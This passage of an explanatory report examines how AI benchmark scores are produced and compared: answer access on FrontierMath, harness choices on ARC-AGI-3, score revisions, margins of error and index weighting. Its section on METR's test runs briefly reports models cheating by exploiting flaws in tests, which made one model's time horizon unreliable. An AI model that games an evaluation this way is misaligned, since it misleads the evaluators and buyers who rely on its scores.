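Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest. At the time, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath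 Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had held back.

There is no sign that access helped OpenAI's models much, but the check could have missed a moderate advantage because Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the easier tiers and 20 problems in the hardest. OpenAI also had the text of every problem in the easier tiers and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

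Epoch still runs FrontierMath and still discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch released a revised version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The revised version has 338 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Twelve are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the others.

Scores are now so high that OpenAI's access matters less. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra on Tier 4, which matches solving 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. If the score covers all 41, Astra must have solved nearly every problem that Epoch had held back, and memorised answers could not explain that.

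Epoch AI's newest test, introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has no answer key that a sponsor could see in advance. Its 68 questions, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, were all unsolved as of August. They are stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and a model has to prove or disprove each one.

Ownership of tests is also an issue for evaluators that borrow them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in the current Intelligence Index, several of which come from companies with products of their own. FrontierCode, which counts for 15% of the index, comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, which sells human feedback to companies that train models. Until October the index also included Artificial Analysis' own version of OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

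Developers' models do some of the marking. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the answers. It uses all three to reduce the risk that a judge will favour answers from its own model family.

### What a conflict of interest implies about a score

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a score and suggests which way it might be wrong, but it isn't evidence that the score is wrong. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers, yet the comparison with the held-back problems found no clear advantage. A conflict can even make a result more believable when the result goes against the evaluator's interest, as with the launch-day index score for Astra. A flattering score from the same source deserves less trust until someone else has repeated it.

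Most of the documented problems involve choices about what to test or disclose, and there is little sign that anyone altered a score. Meta chose which version of Llama 4 people would vote on, and Epoch chose what to disclose and when. An investor or a large customer could more easily influence which tests go into an index than change a test's result, and outsiders would have more trouble detecting that influence.

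Statisticians can estimate how much one of these choices, the private testing of many variants, could have inflated a lead. Suppose a company tests 27 variants with independent results, and none is better than a rival's model. There is about a 75% chance that at least one will beat the rival by a margin that a single variant would reach by luck one time in twenty. Real variants of a model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they offer fewer chances to be lucky. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants call for about as much extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

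Nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many it could have tried before a given lead stopped being convincing. They did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models on fixed sets of questions. Of 394 gaps between adjacent models, 391 were too small to be convincing even if the company had tested only one model. Among the few larger gaps they examined, one would stop being convincing if the company had tried three variants, and another would remain convincing after every adjustment they made.

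The pattern probably holds for launch-day results too, although neighbours in a list of hundreds of models are naturally closer together than the leaders of a frontier ranking. A new model's lead of a point or so could be luck, so suspicions about the evaluator hardly matter there. Private testing of variants is unlikely to fully explain a wide lead. Hidden selection matters most for leads in between, where it is useful to know how many variants the developer tried. Yang and Chen's method cannot help if a model has trained on the answers, because that could produce a lead of any size.

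## How is a launch-day score produced, and why do two testers get different ones?

Two testers can get different scores for the same model even when neither has a stake in the result. Each tester has to decide what software to run the model in, how long to let it think, how many times to try each task and what to accept as a correct answer. One of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between successive versions of a model.

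### The steps of a test run

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in unusual detail how one evaluator tests a model. METR gives models well-defined tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon from their times and the model's successes and failures. The process takes at least a week or two, so the results often come out after the launch, but a faster tester faces most of the same choices.

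METR begins by setting up access to the model and finding out how it behaves. With an unreleased model, this means controlling who can use it and fixing problems with unfamiliar features of the developer's API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, METR has to choose a hosting company that will run the model correctly and reliably and keep no data from the tests, because the tasks are private. A tester who picks a poor host will count some of the host's errors against the model.

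The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting the prompt, harness and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. METR does this on a small set of development tasks that it keeps separate from the main test. It chooses a harness, which may be a general research design or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It also fixes causes of failure that are unrelated to the model's ability. For example, a model might know how to repair a bug but keep calling the editing tool in the wrong format.

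The tester has to decide when to stop adjusting the harness. METR tunes its harness on separate tasks, because tuning it on the main test would fit it to those particular tasks and make the score too high. Stopping too early makes the score too low. At launch that is probably the more common mistake, since the developer has had months to learn how its model works best and an outsider may have had a few days.

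METR then runs the main test, with six independent attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in all. Repeated attempts matter because models are inconsistent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who tried each task once would have marked that last group right or wrong partly by luck. ARC Prize bases each score it publishes on a single run.

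The tester also sets limits on how much text a model may produce and how long it may take. If the limits are too tight, a slow but capable model fails. METR checks afterwards whether the limits were high enough. It also often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

After the runs finish, METR checks them for cheating. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide which to re-score. The reviewers have to judge whether a model exploited a flaw in the test or found a legitimate shortcut, and the result can depend heavily on their judgment. Cheating made METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

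METR calculates the time horizon last, by fitting a curve to the results. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in this step involving regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), though the models' answers had not changed. Earlier models' figures changed less.

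Scoring simpler tests takes judgement too. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is multiple choice, so a model that guesses should get about 25%. Epoch AI found that three older open-weight models did worse than that, including Yi-34B-Chat at 15%. Epoch gives no points for an answer that isn't in the required format, and these models often got the format wrong. ARC Prize marks any task a model could not finish as incorrect on its leaderboards. Both rules are defensible, but a more lenient tester would report higher scores for the same models.

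### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The harness has caused the most argument on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), stated in March that people could solve every game. The best frontier model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

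ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many actions it needs to complete each level compared with a human, not on the share of games it solves. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns no extra credit. Later levels count for more in the overall score. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking longer.

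When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, the human baseline in this formula was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's September comparison of Astra with people instead used the median player, who is easier to beat.

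A model that loses track of what it has learned has to explore again, and the squaring in the formula increases the penalty for each wasted move. How the harness handles memory therefore probably matters more here than on a test of separate questions.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July, OpenAI published an explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% on ARC Prize's hidden games, five days after Claude Opus 5 had overtaken it with 30.2%. OpenAI staff had looked through Sol's attempts and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

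ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol eventually lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI reran the test with two API features that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from step to step. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

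OpenAI had an interest in this result, and it used public games that anyone could have studied in advance. But it compared the same model on the same games, so any familiarity with them should have helped Sol in both harnesses. One other difference was that OpenAI limited the history to 175,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) rather than characters. OpenAI says this mattered little because most of the text is game grids, in which each character is one token. The best reason to believe the finding is that ARC Prize later saw an even larger gap when it tested a different model on hidden games.

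### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran that model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were the two that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness and published every score, with costs at list prices.

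| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
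| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The effort setting hardly changed the score with the adapter but changed it a lot in the standard harness, where Astra had to work out more from scratch at each move.

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, and no reasoning was the most expensive, probably because a model that thinks more makes fewer moves, and every move means sending it the game's history again. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

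Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% at low effort in the standard harness. ARC Prize did not explain the difference, and because it ran each setting once, nobody can tell how much of it is chance.

OpenAI's advance press draft gave a score of 98.6%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That matches the adapter score at maximum effort rather than the 99.9% at high effort. The difference is tiny, but choosing the best setting could matter a lot on a benchmark where results vary more.

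Each of the 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and together they cost about $358,000 at list prices. ARC Prize's post on Astra does not mention the limit. The policy allows developers to donate API credits, so ARC Prize may have paid much less. Either way, the limit now seems less likely to explain why Claude Fable 5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score.

### What should a fair test hold constant?

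ARC Prize originally allowed only its own harness on the official leaderboard because a harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. Someone who knows a game can write software that guides the model through it, and the score then partly measures that person's work. The Decoder described a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

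A common minimal harness removes this kind of help, so differences between scores should come from the models. ARC Prize also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That requirement is reasonable for measuring how close a model is to general intelligence, as the ARC-AGI series is meant to do.

OpenAI replied that nobody uses its models this way. It trains them to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, as they do in its products. A harness that deletes these messages puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. OpenAI therefore recommended comparing models with tests that use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex.

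The two sides mainly disagree about whether memory features belong to the model or are outside help. The Duke harness was clearly outside help, because it worked on only one of the two games. OpenAI's features, by contrast, contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3, and anyone who pays for the API can use them.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series and co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" off limits but general settings available to every API user fair. He acknowledged that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

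OpenAI was right that giving every model the same harness does not necessarily treat them equally. If one developer has trained its model to rely on saved reasoning and another has not, a harness that deletes the reasoning will lower the first model's score more. The Decoder also described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, the July comparison between Sol and Claude Opus 5 was unfair to OpenAI even by ARC Prize's own standard.

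But OpenAI's approach makes it harder to tell what has improved. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it doesn't know what Astra remembers from one move to the next. A developer could also tune a general memory feature to suit a well-known benchmark. And if harnesses can differ, a weaker model in a good harness can look as capable as a stronger one.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%. Strands makes open-source software for building AI agents, and its harness let Opus 5 search a log of past moves and write and run its own programs. Strands reported results on 25 games, the number of public games, so the two scores probably come from different games as well as different harnesses. Still, the gap is far too large for the choice of games to explain all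 of it, and Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level with its own harness.

Which test is better depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that will use Astra through OpenAI's API, with the memory features on, should look at the adapter score. The standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself has improved, or to a company that plans to use several developers' models in its own simple software. ARC Prize decided in September to report both.

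The highest-scoring model can also depend on the harness. ARC Prize published its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which must be its adapter score. With adapters, then, the three models are within three points of each other. The benchmark is saturated under those conditions, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. In the standard harness, which is less realistic, they are more than 30 points apart, so that test still distinguishes them for now.

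### Comparing scores from different harnesses

In September, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, a difference The Next Web still called an enormous jump. About 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from the change of harness.

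Sol has no verified score on the hidden games with the adapter. The closest figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, even though ARC Prize considers the hidden games easier and expects models to do better on them. So there is no reliable way to convert a public score into a hidden one.

In July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Sol had come out ahead of Claude Opus 5, 38.3% to 30.2%, but the two scores came from different games and different harnesses. Sol's score was from the public games in OpenAI's harness, while the official score for Opus 5 was from the hidden games in ARC Prize's harness. Opus 5 had also run only at high effort. Sol may have been the better player, but we can't tell from these two scores.

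The September mistake was easy to make because OpenAI wrote at the top of its launch page that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the harness. But reporters could have avoided it that day by reading ARC Prize's post. Buntz (2026) gave the lower score first and mentioned the adapter in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

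ARC Prize has not entirely fixed the problem on its own site. Its leaderboard notes explain the two harness labels, but its list of results omits them and puts the ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column, where GPT-6 has 99.95% and GPT-5.6 has 7.78%. Anyone who copies the two numbers from that page will repeat the error that The Next Web corrected.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of the games, so OpenAI could work out why Sol had done badly. Most disagreements between testers are harder to resolve. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points.

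After 16 runs, bad luck is very unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Epoch believed the two testers had used different settings, but it could not identify which ones mattered, because testers often don't publish theirs. Epoch had used the API's default temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), no system prompt, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no worked examples.

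The gap was bigger on FrontierMath. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, while OpenAI had announced just over 25% in December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had shown in December, and a customer who bought it because of the December score would have got a noticeably weaker model.

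In both cases the developer's score was higher, but that doesn't prove the developer exaggerated. A developer knows how to get the best from its own model, and an outsider may use settings that hold the model back, as ARC Prize's harness seems to have done with Sol. It is more useful to check whether customers can use the developer's settings. Anyone can turn on the memory features that Astra used, but the version of o3 that scored 25% was never on general sale.

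Two cases also cannot show how common such gaps are. Reuel and colleagues found frequent disagreements, which is better evidence, though it does not show whether developers usually report the higher number. It does mean that a difference of a few points between a developer and an outside tester is ordinary and not in itself a sign of bad faith.

Developers also create gaps when they compare their own model with rivals under unequal conditions. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes the case of GPT-4o on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. OpenAI reported 88.7% for its own model, which had reasoned step by step, beside scores for other models that had not. Tested in the same way as the others, GPT-4o got 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI stated the method in a caption, but not that it had tested the others differently.

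Chan found a different problem in Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had compared the model with OpenAI's figures for the first version of GPT-4, then a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan didn't think Anthropic had behaved unreasonably and, having used both models, considered Opus slightly better.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* noted that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

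The missing tasks probably do not explain Astra's lead, because Astra would have had to score about 70 points higher on those nine tasks than on the test as a whole. The effort settings are a bigger problem for the claim about cost, since maximum effort can add a lot of expense for a small gain. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at maximum effort but tied with its rivals at 62 at the xhigh setting. OpenAI's result therefore supports the claim that Astra did better on the test, but a buyer comparing prices needs to know what Fable costs at a lower setting.

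Even a single developer's numbers can change within a day. The Next Web reported that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found changes to five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a figure that came from a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell.

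OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Noise could explain some of the changes, but Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score moved by almost ten points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious and described the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They had looked in Astra's system card for the hallucination test's method and could not find even the number of questions.

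Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that developers are often still settling the final version, harness and grading in the hours before a launch. Some of the changes also favoured Anthropic, including two higher scores on HealthBench Professional. Chen proposed requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. Without that explanation, a reader looking at the 83% for Fable 5.1 cannot tell whether OpenAI corrected an error, changed the harness or ran the test again.

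## How precise is a score, and what does a single index number mean?

Two testers who use the same harness, settings and marking rules can still get different scores for the same model by chance. Readers need to know how large this variation could be, because a lead of two or three points can decide the headline at a launch. The variation is fairly easy to estimate for a single benchmark. A composite index is harder to judge because the firm that compiles it chooses the tests and their weights, and can change both.

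### Two kinds of chance error

Luck affects a score through the model's inconsistency from run to run and through the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on technical work done by typing commands into a terminal, has 66 tasks, and a different 66 could have suited a particular model better or worse.

If a benchmark has n tasks and the tester runs each one r times, a single formula covers both effects:

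variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × r)

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of a score's variance is its standard error, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the score. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the score is a 95% confidence interval. If a tester repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score.

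Suppose a model scores 60% on the 66 tasks, with one run each. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with a 60% chance of success is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Dividing by 66 and taking the square root gives about 0.06, so the standard error is about 6 points and the 95% interval is about ±12. The model's true score could plausibly be from 48% to 72%.

Running the test again has a limited effect because extra runs shrink only the second part of the formula. If two thirds of the variance lies between tasks, three runs of each task lower the standard error from 6 points to about 5.3, and a hundred runs would lower it only to 4.9. Reducing it much further requires more tasks, and halving it takes about four times as many.

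The two-thirds share is an assumption, but a realistic one. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of METR's mid-length tasks. If it passed those half the time, two thirds of the variance in its results on the mid-length tasks came from differences between tasks.

Nobody drew the 66 tasks at random from a larger pool, so it is fair to object to treating them as a sample. The choice of tasks doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model would get the same score again, and the margin after three runs is then about ±4 points. But a buyer cares about tasks outside the test, and for that purpose the margin is about ±10. Both figures are correct, so a margin of error means little unless the tester explains what it covers.

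Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and reported a margin of error of three points. With that many runs, variation between runs alone would account for only about half a point, so nearly all of the margin must come from the choice of questions. The error bars in Epoch's main charts cover one standard error on either side, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

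Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a margin for most scores, and some margins are above five points. One score is 63.33% ± 0.00. A margin that accounted for the choice of tasks could not be zero for a score like that, so this one probably measures only how much the runs differed.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and a tester can answer that more precisely than the separate margins suggest. Models tend to find the same tasks hard. If both take the same test, an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. In the formula for the variance of a difference, this appears as a subtraction:

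variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Comparing two models question by question measures the gap between their scores more precisely when they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends this paired comparison and reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question-by-question scores on popular benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing makes the standard error of the difference about 30% smaller.

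In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ran each model three times on all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-6 Astra passed 117 of its 198 runs (59.1%), Claude Fable 5.1 passed 103 (52.0%), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%.

Each model's score has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so the margin on the difference between two models is about ±15 points without pairing, or about ±10 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. Astra's seven-point lead over Fable 5.1 is inside both margins and could easily be luck, so the test is weak evidence that Astra is better at this kind of work. Its 19-point lead over its predecessor, Sol, is outside both margins and is good evidence of an improvement.

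A reader needs each model's result on each task to calculate the paired margin exactly. With only the two averages, the reader has to guess the correlation, as above.

A common shortcut is to call two models tied if their confidence intervals overlap. Artificial Analysis did something like this in its launch results for Fable 5.1, which had an Elo rating of 1,853 on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, compared with 1,824 for Claude Opus 5. (Elo ratings, as in chess, come from head-to-head comparisons.) The firm noted that the intervals overlapped and described the lead as within the margin. This shortcut is a little too cautious. If two scores each have a standard error of 5.3 points, their intervals overlap until the scores are about 21 points apart, although a gap of 15 is already unlikely to be luck.

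### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is a length of time rather than a percentage, so its margin of error works differently. METR starts from the model's results on each task and the task's length in human time. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes. One way to write it is:

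chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, (t / h)^b equals one quarter, so if b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

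METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, it runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the Opus range is about 13 times the bottom, and estimates this uncertain cannot show which model is ahead.

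The intervals are so wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person more than 16 hours. If the slope b is 1, a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours should pass about 35% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 55 hours should pass about 77%. On five tasks, that is a difference of only about two passes. Shorter tasks add some information, but curves with different slopes can fit the same results on short tasks and still cross 50% at very different task lengths.

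In a simple bootstrap of 228 tasks, about one redraw in eight would contain two or fewer of the five longest tasks, so its estimate of the horizon would rest almost entirely on shorter ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Writing longer tasks would help, but it is expensive because a single attempt at a 30-hour task takes a skilled professional most of a week.

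Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, is nearly four times GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The two newer models' intervals overlap almost completely, so the figures don't show which has the longer horizon.

People who need dependable work might prefer a horizon at a 99% success rate. METR does not report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to a few broken tasks.

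### What goes into the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is often the number that attracts the most attention on launch day. In the current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis divides the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The last column of this table is calculated from the weights and the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task | Most that one task can add to the index |
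|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that last several weeks | 15% | 91 | 1 | Not fixed (Elo rating) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 657 | 1 | 0.01 points |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 | 0.11 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a terminal | 10% | 66 | 3 | 0.15 points |
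| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 70 | 3 | 0.21 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.25 points |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and hallucination | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Under 0.01 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 points |

One physics problem in CritPt counts for as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. The tests with the fewest tasks are the least precise, yet they have a large share of the weight. This may be reasonable, since long, realistic tasks are expensive to write and run, and the firm presumably thinks they are worth the extra noise.

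AA-Briefcase scores are probably less precise than scores from 91 unrelated tasks would be, because its 91 tasks belong to only four business scenarios, and tasks in the same scenario share source files. A model that struggles with one scenario may do badly on many of its tasks. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error. If results within a scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the 91 tasks would give about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

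A benchmark with a 15% weight adds 1.5 points to the index for every 10 points a model gains on it. For AA-Briefcase, the firm subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, so at the same 15% weight, a gain of 100 Elo adds 0.75 points to the index.

Even a component with a small weight can matter if models differ enough on it. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Avoiding hallucination counted for 5% of version 4.3 of the index, so the improvement added about two points. Astra's 19-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10%, added nearly two more. Together, these gains account for about four of the six points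 by which Astra beat Sol.

A customer who will never use a model for terminal work, and checks every fact anyway, could reasonably ignore most of that lead. The order at the top also depends on how the tests are weighted. When version 5 came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 led Astra by four points on FrontierCode and trailed it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would have reduced Opus 5.5's one-point lead by 0.8 points.

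No set of weights is correct for everyone, because people need different things from a model. Six models led at least one of the nine benchmarks in version 5 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored only 46 overall but had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. The overall ranking would mislead a developer choosing a model for the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests.

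The score also depends on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a difference many times larger than its lead over Astra.

### The index's margin of error

For version 4.2 of the index, in September, the firm estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats of every dataset with certain models. Repeating the same questions measures only how much a model's results vary between runs, so the estimate does not include error from the choice of tasks. It also cannot account for the choice of weights, which depends on judgement rather than chance.

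By a rough calculation, the choice of tasks could nearly triple the index's margin of error. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt make up half of the current index, and none has more than 132 tasks. If a model scores about 50% on each and two thirds of the variance lies between tasks, its inconsistency from run to run on these four tests alone gives the index a margin of about ±0.9 points, which is close to the firm's estimate. Including the choice of tasks raises the margin to about ±2.6 points.

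This calculation is approximate. FrontierCode gives partial credit, which makes its scores vary less than the calculation assumes, but the calculation also leaves out AA-Briefcase and its four scenarios. A paired comparison of two models, with a correlation of 0.5, also has a margin of about ±2.6 points. By this estimate, Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra could easily be luck, and its three-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, is close to the margin.

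Artificial Analysis's figure is reasonable for judging whether the firm would get the same number if it reran the index, but too small for judging whether one model is generally better than another at the kinds of work in the index.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval beside each score in its composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about two weeks earlier, scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The two intervals overlap, and the likely difference between the models' scores is small.

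### How the index changed in September 2026

In early September, Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in four days, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. None of the models in this table changed during that time.

| Index version | Date | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Launch scores, 1 and 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 |
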